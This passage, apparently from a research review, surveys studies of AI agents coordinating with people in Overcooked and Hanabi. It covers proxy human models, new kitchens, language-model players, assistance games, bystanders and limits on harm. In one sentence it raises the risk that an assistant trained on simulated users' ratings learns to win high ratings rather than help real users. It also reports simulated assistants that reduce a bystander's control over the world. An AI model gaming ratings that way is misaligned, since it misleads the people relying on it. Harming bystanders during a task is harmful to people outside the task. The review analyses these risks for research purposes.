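| Liang and colleagues | Agents with simulated training partners did as well or better with GAMMA in every kitchen | Higher average with GAMMA in all six comparisons, five of them significant |
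| Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* | COLE first in all five kitchens | COLE ahead in three kitchens, about level in one, slightly behind MEP in one |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | State-blocking agent first in all five kitchens | State-blocking agent first in all five kitchens |
| Biswas and colleagues, Counter Circuit only | HSP, then MEP, then COLE and FCP level | COLE, then MEP, then HSP, then FCP |

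The proxy in Liang and colleagues' study correctly indicated that GAMMA would help agents whose training partners were all simulated. It was much less informative about agents that had learned from human data, and did not show the large advantage of the human-adjusted agent in Counter Circuit. This would be expected if agents score higher with a proxy that resembles their training partners.

Liang and colleagues claim that their best agent beat the strongest existing method by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other, but the average scores in their own results give about 20% and 9%. Some of their p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹³ with 80 people, are as hard to trust as those of Chaudhary and colleagues. Like Gessler and colleagues, they based their Fictitious Co-Play pool on only eight self-play agents, which may help explain why the resulting agent averaged only 26 points with people in Counter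 Circuit.

Li and colleagues show most clearly how scores with a fixed proxy can rank agents in the wrong order. Their method, COLE, keeps a population of agents, identifies which of them the others fail to cooperate with, and gives the learning agent more practice with those. COLE outscored its rivals in all five kitchens when paired with the proxy. The researchers also had 130 students play each kitchen twice, once with COLE and once with one of four other agents. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, COLE scored slightly lower with people than MEP did, an agent that trains with a population chosen for variety.

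Recordings of the games suggested a reason. The MEP agent always went round the loop anticlockwise, so people soon learned its route and fitted in with it. COLE changed its route according to the situation, which led to more conflicts. The students' favourable ratings of MEP in this kitchen seem justified, since teams with MEP also scored more points and being easy to adapt to is a real merit in a partner. Li and colleagues, however, call the ratings misconceptions caused by MEP's fixed and easily learned strategy. The proxy couldn't benefit from how easy the strategy was to learn, because the proxy doesn't learn. Overall, the students still preferred COLE to MEP, with an average rating of 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference.

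In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tests with proxies and tests with people produced the same winner in every kitchen. The method penalizes partners during training for getting close to certain states of the game, which forces them to find other ways of doing the job. It then trains an agent with those partners and with copies of itself. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games. The agreement is encouraging, but the new agent would probably have come first with almost any test partner, because it was also much stronger than most of its rivals in games between agents. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 246 points with a copy of itself, while no rival got above 158.

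The ranking below the winner is more informative, though this evidence concerns cross-play and not the proxy. For games with people, the appendix reports an average of 2.9 deliveries for the state-blocking agent. E3T, whose training partners mix its own moves with random ones, had 2.6, MEP had 2.1, FCP and GAMMA each had 1.4, and self-play had 1.2. It is unclear whether these figures count the whole team's deliveries or only the agent's. In cross-play with agents trained by the same method, averaged over the five kitchens, FCP came second and E3T and MEP came last, so cross-play was evidently a poor guide to how these six agents ranked with people.

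Biswas and colleagues, using imitation models from the toolkit ZSC-Eval, found the worst mismatch between rankings with models and rankings with people. In Counter Circuit, COLE tied for last when paired with the models but came first when paired with people. In Forced Coordination, the order changed less, and FCP came last with both kinds of partner. The Counter Circuit result is more worrying because COLE had ranked first in the same kitchen when tested with Li and colleagues' proxy. The two studies compared different sets of agents, but a method's rank can apparently depend on which imitation model is used to test it.

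Tests with people don't always rank agents the same way either. Liang and colleagues found that GAMMA scored more than twice as high as an FCP agent when paired with people in Counter Circuit, but the state-blocking study found no difference in deliveries between GAMMA and FCP across five kitchens. The two research groups trained their agents differently and recruited different people, so part of any mismatch between a proxy and one group of participants would also appear between two groups of participants. To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the proxy, researchers would need to test the same agents with at least two groups of people and check how closely the groups agree.

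For now, a model that imitates people seems good enough to identify an agent that fails with unfamiliar partners, and to detect when one agent trained without human data is much better than another. It is much less reliable for choosing between strong agents with similar scores, which researchers usually need to do when they compare a new method with the best existing one.

### Language models as simulated users

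Developers of AI assistants have the same reasons to avoid tests with people, and can ask a language model to play the user. They might describe a traveller who wants to change a flight, let the model talk to the assistant as that traveller, and check whether the booking changed. Unlike a cloned cook, this simulated user needs no recordings of people doing the task. But only the description and what the model learned from its training text tie its behaviour to what travellers do.

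A language model can be given a description of a group's conventions and still not play like its members. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, as a Hanabi player. With the two-player proxies, it averaged 5.43 points when it received only a description of the current game. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions raised this to 9.91, but it still scored zero in at least half of its games. With three players, the description of the conventions made almost no difference (14.38 and 14.62). The model played only 100 games in each condition, and newer models may do better. It also played the agent's role, not the person's. Still, if someone had used it to stand in for a hanab.live player, it would often have lost the game even with the conventions described to it.

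Simulated users in conversation could have the same weaknesses as cloned players. A simulated traveller that drifts from its description early on may pursue the wrong goal for the rest of the exchange. If developers also train the assistant on the simulated traveller's ratings, the assistant may learn to get high ratings from the simulated traveller rather than to help real ones. Without a record of earlier conversations, the simulated traveller also can't learn to reword requests that the assistant tends to misunderstand, as a regular customer might.

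A simulated user could also be more patient than a real one. Suppose one assistant asks eight questions before it changes a flight and another asks two. A model that answers every question promptly may rate them equally, while some real travellers would give up on the assistant that asks eight. Checking whether the model's wording is realistic wouldn't reveal this problem. Developers would have to give the same assistants to real and simulated users, as the Overcooked researchers did with their agents, and check whether both groups rank the assistants in the same order.

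## How far do results carry beyond the layouts and players they came from?

Most Overcooked studies test an agent with a new partner, either a person or an imitation model, in the same kitchen where the agent trained.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, compare an agent trained in a single kitchen to a household robot that can work with people in only one bedroom. They tested such agents in 100 new kitchens, using agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and by E3T, a method in which training partners make some of their moves at random. The agents scored zero in all 100. They also failed when they played with people in a kitchen they had not trained in, and people rated them the most frustrating partners in the study.

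Jha and colleagues think that an agent trained in only one kitchen learns something like "go to the third square from the left and interact" instead of "put the onion in the pot". Both rules work equally well in training because the pot never moves.

### Practising in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to train an agent in many kitchens. They used ordinary self-play and call their method Cross-Environment Cooperation. For each training game, a program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and puts the onions, plates, pots and serving squares in new places along them. It ensures that the cooks can reach at least one of each, and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard arrangements from training.

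These agents could work with separately trained partners in the 100 new kitchens. In the five standard kitchens, they had a higher average cross-play score than agents trained in those kitchens. This is surprising for a self-play method, but it fits the state-coverage explanation, since an agent trained in many kitchens has encountered many more situations.

When Jha and colleagues gave the agents another 100 million timesteps of practice in one standard kitchen, their cross-play scores improved in the standard kitchens but fell in the 100 new ones.

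Eighty people on Prolific played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They scored higher with an agent trained in many other kitchens, which had never seen either layout, than with a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained on the layout being played (p < .001). They scored higher still with E3T, which had also trained on that layout, but they rated the multi-kitchen agent better. It also collided with people less often than any other agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way is useful in almost any kitchen, so an agent learns to do it by training in many of them. They add that adapting to people can lower the score, because some people play inefficiently.

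### How new is a new kitchen?

The 100 test kitchens came from the same program as the training kitchens, so they had the same five wall plans. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test. Its agents train in kitchens that a program makes by placing up to 15 walls and one or two of each item on a grid. They then play in the five standard kitchens, whose walls the training kitchens don't reuse.

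The best of their methods uses a second program that learns to design kitchens while the agent practises, much as Chaudhary and colleagues' adversary searched for difficult partners. That agent averaged 13 points with a copy of itself, which is less than one soup per game. An agent trained in the five test kitchens averaged 217. The training kitchens were part of the problem, because about a quarter of the randomly generated ones were impossible to cook in, and the design methods tended to produce simple, open kitchens that gave little practice in tight spaces.

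Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested agents in 32 kitchens made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simpler ones. A person who can cook in a kitchen can also cook in its mirror image, but the agents' scores varied widely even between kitchens that called for the same strategy.

The researchers then retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in these 32 kitchens, where they averaged 0.46 points, compared with about 131 in the five standard kitchens in the original study. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and the original team might have got better results from the method. Still, a drop this large suggests that the agents had learned little beyond finding pots and onions in new places within familiar walls.

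The wall plans may not be the only reason Jha and colleagues' agents did so much better in the standard kitchens than the agents in the harder test. Jha and colleagues' agents also trained for more than seven times as many timesteps, and all their training kitchens were usable.

### New kitchens and new partners together

Jha and colleagues also varied the partners and the kitchens together by combining their method with E3T. In the five standard kitchens, the average cross-play score fell from 131 to 28. The combined agent's partner made half its moves at random while the kitchen kept changing, and the researchers think the agent needed a larger network and longer training.

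Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, got a similar combination to work. Like Fictitious Co-Play, their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, trains a pool of partners and then a new agent, but it uses many generated kitchens in both stages. The pool contains an early, middle and late version of each of six self-play agents.

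The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next timestep. It keeps a running summary of the game, which it uses to choose an action and predict its result. Training maximises the team's score minus a penalty for wrong predictions.

When the partner is standing at a pot with an onion in its hands, the agent can predict that the pot will contain one more onion only if it expects the partner to add its onion. The summary therefore needs to include information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

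The summary also reflects the partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues used it to tell early, middle and late partners apart better than chance, and accuracy improved as the game went on. In games with people, the skill estimate loosely matched the players' reported Overcooked experience.

The agent's behaviour changes with the partner's skill too. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot needs two more onions and another pot needs one. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, since the partner will probably bring the last onion. With a weak partner, the agent tends to complete the soup in the other pot.

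In games between agents in 100 new kitchens, the single-layout methods failed again, and the new agent outscored agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method. But the study's 73 human participants each played in only one layout, either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents. They scored higher with the new agent than with any of the others, and rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

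The new agent's training had included the wall plans of both layouts, but not the layouts themselves. The six agents also did not include E3T, which had beaten the multi-kitchen agent in Jha and colleagues' games with people. It is therefore unclear whether people would score higher with the new agent than with the best specialist.

Both research groups define a new kitchen as a game with a different starting position. The possible states, the actions, their effects, the reward and the length of the game all stay the same. In every kitchen, two cooks made the same onion soup by the same rules and shared the points. The results provide little evidence about kitchens with a third cook or a new recipe, or about partners with different priorities, such as keeping the counter clean over making another soup.

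### Language models as players

General-purpose language models were not trained on one particular kitchen, and they can start playing in a new one from a description or picture, without further training. This removes one obstacle to transfer, but a good score in one test may still not carry over to another.

*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, October 2026) tests five models in 20 kitchens based on levels from the commercial game, with four orders in each. The models have to work out where things are mainly from a picture, but the game pauses while they think and handles the walking for them.

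| Player | Orders completed | Commands with a valid action and target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 84.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.8% | 75.6% |
| Handwritten program that knows where everything is | 21.3% | not graded |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.5% | 49.7% |

These figures are weak evidence about coordination with a stranger, because one model controls both cooks. Each model also played each kitchen only once in these conditions, at low reasoning effort. The instructions may matter too. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 Astra completed 31 of the 80 orders with instructions of about 3,600 words and 21 with about 440 words, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .21).

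In *Theory of Scene* (2026), published a month earlier, pairs of language-model agents delivered the dish in almost every game, so the researchers instead compared how many dishes each pair delivered in 50 steps. Each agent could reach every station and knew the full recipe. Both tests are based on Overcooked, but their results differ so much that a language model's "Overcooked score" means little without a description of the kitchen and what the model can see.

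*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents with unfamiliar simulated partners. It found that an agent can work out what its partner is doing but still carry on with an outdated plan. For example, it might set off to fetch an onion, notice that its partner has started fetching onions too, and keep going when it should get a dish. In the paper's method, the agent drops its plan when its partner's actions contradict the agent's assumptions. Simpler rules could earn similar scores only by making the agent replan more than 100 times per game.

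*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison for Hanabi, testing 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *The Convention Gap* (2026) includes games between GPT-5.4 and rule-based partners, but it used altered rules and some games ended early, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

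Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models in one team. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents scored far worse with separately trained partners than with themselves. Language models may share more conventions because they learned from similar text, including advice for human players, but the mixed-team result comes from only one pair of models.

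Models that learn from similar text don't always adopt the same conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* describes a game with three colours, three ranks and a single life, in which Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT 5.2 a hint about 1s to get it to play a red 1 it had just drawn. The hint also covered an older yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played one. GPT 5.2 followed a convention popular with human players, that partners only hint cards that will be played later. It therefore assumed that both 1s were playable and played the older one, and the team scored zero.

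Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether training on Hanabi helps with a different cooperative task. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ratings of Hanabi moves, then had teams of ten copies play a guessing game. Each copy proposes a number without seeing the others', and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the team learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The trained model won 73% of games and the original won 61%. A repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same result.

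This is a rare example of a benefit from Hanabi carrying over to another cooperative task. But the trained model also got better at answering questions about long texts and slightly better at following instructions, so it may have won more games for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. Its teammates were also copies of itself, and none of these language-model results come from games with people.

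### When a calculation can replace a new study

Researchers can sometimes calculate what a result would be in another setting. Suppose an agent averages 100 points with people who lead and 40 with people who follow. In a study where 80% of people lead, its average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. In a workplace where 30% lead, its expected average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58.

This can change which agent is better. A second agent that averages 75 with each kind of person would score lower than the first agent in the study (75 to 88) but higher in the workplace (75 to 58). The first agent is better only if more than seven in twelve people lead.

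Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a similar example from medicine. A trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, they can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

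average effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles × share in New York)

The theory of transportability sets out when such calculations are valid. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each point where the two places might differ. *Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) provides a procedure that finds a valid formula whenever the diagram allows one. The accuracy of the answer depends on the diagram, which researchers have to base on knowledge of the two places.

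The workplace calculation fails if the workplace has a kind of partner the study lacked, such as people who lead at first and then expect the agent to take over. If such people make up a fifth of the staff, and the agent could average anywhere from 0 to 100 points with them, the overall average could fall anywhere in a 20-point range.

Reweighting results by partner also fails if a new task changes how well an agent scores with each partner. Jha and colleagues' agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in new kitchens, which no reweighting of their partners in the original kitchen would have predicted.

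Whether people lead may depend on how the agent behaves. If it waits for instructions, someone who usually follows may start to lead. A survey of how employees behave with each other would then give the wrong weights for leaders and followers.

Small groups also make the forecast imprecise. In a study of 25 people, about the size of Sarkar and colleagues' online study, only five would be followers if 80% were leaders. Those five people's results would get 70% of the weight in the workplace forecast.

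Researchers could make these calculations easier by reporting scores separately for different kinds of player. Zhang and colleagues, for example, already asked participants how much experience they had with Overcooked. Breaking down the scores by experience would let readers estimate how well the agent would do with novices in the same kitchen, though not in a different setting such as a hospital.

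### How often do laboratory results hold elsewhere?

When the task changes too much for a calculation, psychology research provides a rough base rate. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) collected 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results on the same topic from 82 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many earlier ones).

The correlation between laboratory and field effects varied by subfield of psychology. It was about 0.9 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and about 0.5 in social psychology. Effects in social psychology were also the most likely to reverse direction outside the laboratory. Large laboratory effects held up more reliably than small or medium ones.

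A correlation as high as 0.9 means only that topics with larger effects in the laboratory also tend to have larger effects in the field. The sizes could still differ, since the correlation would be perfect even if every effect were half as large in the field.

It is unclear which subfield is the better guide for Overcooked and Hanabi. The players do a job together, as in research on work, but the results also depend on how people react to a partner, which is closer to social psychology. Mitchell's comparisons also cover only topics that researchers had studied in both the laboratory and the field. Coordination games are probably further from a hospital ward or a busy road than many laboratory tasks are from their field versions, so even 0.5 may be optimistic.

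The pattern for large effects is probably more useful here. It suggests that a large result, such as the sharp drop in self-play agents' scores with unfamiliar partners, is more likely to recur elsewhere than a lead of a few points between two strong agents.

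## What do the games assume about goals, parties, risk and norms?

Defining a game mathematically makes it easier to find the differences between the game and a real task that are likely to matter, because each part of the definition contains an assumption about the setting. The base rates from psychology don't show which differences these are.

Overcooked is a common-payoff Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the kitchen and the cooks' next actions. The game has five parts:

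- The states S are all the possible situations in the kitchen, including where the cooks stand and what is in the pots.
- The actions A are the six moves open to each cook, which make 36 combinations per timestep.
- The transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) gives the probability of each next state.
- The reward R(s, a₁, a₂) is a single number for both cooks, usually 20 when they serve a soup and 0 otherwise.
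- The horizon T is the length of the game, such as 400 timesteps.

Researchers look for the agent policy π_A that maximises the expected total reward with a human policy π_H:

J(π_A, π_H) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Hanabi has the same parts, plus a rule for what each player can see.

The players share a single reward function R, which means they know the goal, agree on it and have a score for it. The expected score J depends only on the players' policies, so nobody outside the game has a stake in the result. Because J is an average, extra points in most games can make up for a disaster in a few. The transition function P and the reward function R stay the same throughout, and so does the partner's policy π_H when the partner is a fixed model. Nothing after timestep T counts, so a cook in Overcooked can leave the counters covered in plates at the end without losing points.

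### A goal that only the person knows

An assistance game drops the assumption that both players know the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant and θ is the goal. The two still share the reward, but only the human can see θ. The human's earlier actions are evidence about what they want, so the assistant's policy has to depend on the history of play.

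Suppose a kitchen assistant initially believes there is an 80% chance that a person wants onion soup and a 20% chance that they want tomato. People who want tomato soup pick up a tomato first 90% of the time, and people who want onion soup do so 5% of the time. If the person picks up a tomato first, the probability that they want tomato soup rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. The hidden recipe in OvercookedV2 poses a small version of this inference problem, with two possible goals.

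### Ruining the tomato soup

A person may also want something other than the highest score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, studied this in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes take many more steps to fetch, so onion soup is the better way to earn points.

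The researchers trained a Fictitious Co-Play agent there. Its simulated partners had all learned to make only onion soup, so the agent never practised with a partner that made tomato soup. Suppose a person who dislikes onions puts two tomatoes in a pot and goes to fetch the third. The agent sees that the pot has room and adds an onion. The mixed soup matches neither order and is worth nothing. Adding an onion would have been right with any of the agent's training partners.

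Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some of the simulated partners preferences of their own. The researchers list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draw a random weight for each. A partner's hidden reward is the weighted sum of these events, so a partner with a high weight for tomatoes and a negative one for onions learns to cook tomato soup. The final agent trains with 36 partners, half of which have hidden rewards while the rest play for the score.

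The table compares HSP in Distant Tomato with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and two other methods that train with varied partners, MEP and TrajDiv.

| Average in Distant Tomato | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a program that only adds tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Score with a program that adds tomatoes half the time and tries to serve soup the other half | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
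| Score with people who preferred onions | 343.7 | 325.1 | 334.7 | 340.3 |
| Wrong ingredients the agent added to a person's tomatoes | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes the agent correctly added to a person's tomatoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The gap in the first row is so large partly because the program keeps adding tomatoes however many soups the agent ruins. The researchers divided 60 volunteers into five groups, and the figures for people come from one of those groups. The agents made fewer than one wrong placement for every two games with that group. The researchers had asked the volunteers to score as many points as possible, so some who liked tomatoes may have switched to onions. In an earlier stage, when volunteers could play however they liked, they ranked HSP the most helpful agent.

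Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would produce it. The proof does not apply to people who adapt their play, and in practice the method covers only preferences that can be described using the researchers' list of events.

An HSP agent still trains to maximise the score, unlike an agent in an assistance game, whose reward is the person's goal. It helps a tomato lover because that is the best way to earn points with such a partner. If a person wanted to keep the counters clear, which earns nothing, the HSP agent would have no reason to help, but an agent in an assistance game would.

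### Helping to build an unknown house

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the person's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The team gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change.

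PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, easily learned to build houses when it knew the blueprint. Without the blueprint, the basic version did not help a simulated person at all, and the best of many variants built only about 7% of the house. The researchers think this is because an untrained assistant mostly guesses wrong and loses points, so it learns to do almost nothing.

The AssistanceZero method separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to simulate the results of different moves before the assistant chooses one. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the person's block changes fell from 200 to 158.

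The final version trained with a simulated person that combined behaviour cloning with planning. This simulated person finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 41% for one that used behaviour cloning alone and 80% for real people.

Sixteen people then tested the assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers. They rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitation assistant's at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

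This is good evidence that an agent can help a person without knowing the goal at the start. But the participants had an exact blueprint that never changed, and the houses came from the same collection as the ones the assistant had trained on. Someone designing their own house may not know what roof they want until they see one, so there may be no fixed goal for the assistant to infer.

### A third player, separate interests and bystanders

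Adding another person to the team adds a third policy to J, but the reward is still shared. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) ran what they believe is the first Overcooked study with two people and one agent. Their training method, IBTS, gives agents a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up with something useful. It then rewards the final agent for steering play towards patterns that earlier teams used to score well.

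Ten people each played alone with the agents, and another 20 played in pairs with one agent at a time. The researchers compared IBTS with MEP and GAMMA in two-player and three-player versions of three kitchens. With one person, IBTS scored significantly higher than the other two only in Pipeline, where ingredients pass through a long chain of steps (251 points versus 217 and 174). With two people, it did so only in Forced Coordination (479 versus 435 and 423).

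The method clearly helped teams of three in a different kitchen from the one where it clearly helped pairs. With only ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed differences in the other kitchens. The maps also changed with team size. Still, the study gives little reason to assume that a result from pairs will hold for larger teams. Participants also trusted the agents less than they trusted their human teammates.

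Everyone in these teams benefited equally from each soup. If people have separate interests, each person has their own reward, and there may no longer be one best plan. Suppose one plan is worth 10 points to one person and 0 to another, while a second plan is worth 4 to each. The first plan has the higher total, but the second gives more to the worse-off person. Someone has to decide which of these the agent should maximise before training can begin.

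Separate rewards also give people a reason to mislead the agent about what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people with different payoffs. It points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory can apply to such games, so strategic behaviour may make people's preferences harder to learn. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describes a way around this problem when people first work for themselves and the robot then maximises the total payoff. If people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work, that work reveals their preferences, because someone pretending to prefer tomatoes, for example, would have to spend that time working on tomatoes instead of what they want.

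An agent may also affect people it isn't there to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that moves boxes around a grid to help a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. The researchers train the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect where things end up.

Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world. If a bystander chooses equally often among four moves that lead to four different squares, the bystander's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the assistant's boxes block all four moves, the bystander stays in the same place whichever move they choose, and empowerment is 0 bits.

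Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Empowerment was lower with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. These percentages don't measure how much empowerment the bystander lost. The rate varied a lot with the assistant's goal, even in identical grids, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Both people were simulated and followed fixed policies, so the bystander could not learn to avoid the assistant or object to it.

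### Mistakes that cost more than points

*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that in Overcooked, two cooks who try to enter the same square stay where they are. After losing a game of Hanabi, players can deal again.

If mistakes can injure people, designers may want to limit the probability of harm as well as raise the average reward. The problem then becomes:

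maximise J(π_A, π_H), subject to Pr(harm during a game) ≤ δ

Suppose one agent averages 200 points and never injures anyone, while another averages 210 but injures its partner once in every 1,000 games. If δ, the highest acceptable probability of injury per game, is one in 10,000, only the first agent is acceptable.

Designers could instead subtract points for each injury, but they would have to make the penalty large enough. With a penalty of c points per injury, the second agent averages 210 − c/1,000, so it stays ahead as long as c is below 10,000, the value of 500 soups. A penalty that sounds severe, such as 5,000 points, would still favour the dangerous agent.

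Showing that an agent stays within a limit on harm also takes much more evidence than estimating its average performance. Strouse and colleagues' 114 participants played 20 games each, for a total of 2,280. If an agent injured nobody in that many independent games, its true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 760 games, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 games without an injury. Researchers could easily simulate that many, but a model that imitates people is trained on few examples of how they behave in rare situations, which may be when injuries are most likely.

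None of the Overcooked and Hanabi experiments described so far set such a limit. Their agents could also learn from millions of failed games, because the game restarted after each one.

### Partners and norms that change

People change how they play from one game to the next, partly because of what the agent does. If π_H,k is a person's policy in game k and h_k is what happened in that game, this can be written as:

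π_H,k+1 = f(π_H,k, h_k)

An agent's current choices affect how its partner will behave later, so the best response to the partner's current behaviour may not earn the most points over a series of games. An agent might do better by giving up a few points in the first game to establish a good routine.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with all possible adaptive partners in a simple repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. For example, one partner might cooperate only if the agent's first move is to fetch an onion, and another only if it is to fetch a tomato. The agent has to make that move before it can tell them apart. Designers therefore have to make assumptions about how people adapt.

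In some experiments, the partner's habits change partway through. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on games with partners that have hidden preferences like those in HSP. The agent chooses its moves using a record of its most recent games with its partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that behaved differently, the agent adjusted without retraining. Each new game replaces the oldest one in the record, so evidence about the previous partner gradually disappears.

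*ConventionPlay* (2026) tests agents that can try to change their partner's convention. Most of the agents it compares adopt the partner's convention within one to three timesteps. The ConventionPlay agent first spends three to six timesteps checking whether the partner will switch to a better one. When some conventions are worth more than others, this raises the score by 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and lowers it by up to 5% with partners that never change. If the gain were 10% and the loss 5%, and the other agents scored about the same with both kinds of partner, checking would raise the average score whenever more than a third of partners were adaptive.

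Checking is easy to justify in the game because a failed attempt wastes only a few timesteps, but it would be harder to justify if the attempt could injure someone.

A changing convention is also simpler than a changing norm, because an agent can still tell from the score whether a new convention works. Suppose a kitchen team decides, after someone gets burned, that nobody may reach across another cook's pot. Reaching across is still possible and saves time, but the team now considers it wrong. The reward function R has changed, and nobody has told the agent. If the agent relies on a record of earlier games, it would find many examples of people reaching across pots. Neither experiment includes such a change.

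### When is it reasonable to leave these things out?

One defence of the games is that a benchmark should isolate a single difficulty. If an agent failed in a test with hidden goals, bystanders, physical danger and changing norms, researchers wouldn't know which of these caused the failure. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 partly to separate coordination from poor state coverage. Yang and colleagues say that their grids are meant to let researchers vary one feature at a time, not to model any real setting.

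This is a good defence when the omitted features do not interact with the one under study. Suppose an agent's score is the sum of a number that depends only on the agent and a number that depends only on the setting. A harder setting then lowers every agent's score by the same amount, so the difference between any two agents stays the same. Replacing the onions with mushrooms would probably not change how two agents compare. But if a feature of the real setting hurts one agent much more than another, a test without that feature can favour the wrong one.

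Partners who adapt are one such feature. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies an Overcooked kitchen where two cooks can make any of three salads, and each cook has to supply one of the salad's two ingredients. The cooks play several games in a row and have to settle on the same salad without talking.

If the partner always makes the same salad, a good strategy is to wait until it picks up an ingredient and then fetch the other one. Agents of five comparison designs, trained in the usual way with fixed partners, succeeded in about 95% of games with such partners. Their success rate fell to between 35% and 56% with partners that had also learned to adapt, because the two cooks often waited for each other to choose. A test with fixed partners therefore rewards waiting, even though waiting causes failures when the partner adapts too.

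The researchers address this with nested training. They first train a group of partners to adapt to cooks with fixed habits, then freeze those partners and train the final agent with them. Since the partners tend to wait, the agent learns to choose a salad first. The table shows how often agents of all six designs, including the researchers' own NestRL, succeeded with adaptive partners they had not trained with.

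| Agent design | Usual training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

LIAMx had the lowest success rate after the usual training and the highest after nested training. Each design had its own set of test partners, so small differences between designs mean little, but the gains from nested training range from 19 to 57 percentage points. Anyone who compared the designs only after the usual training might have discarded LIAMx.

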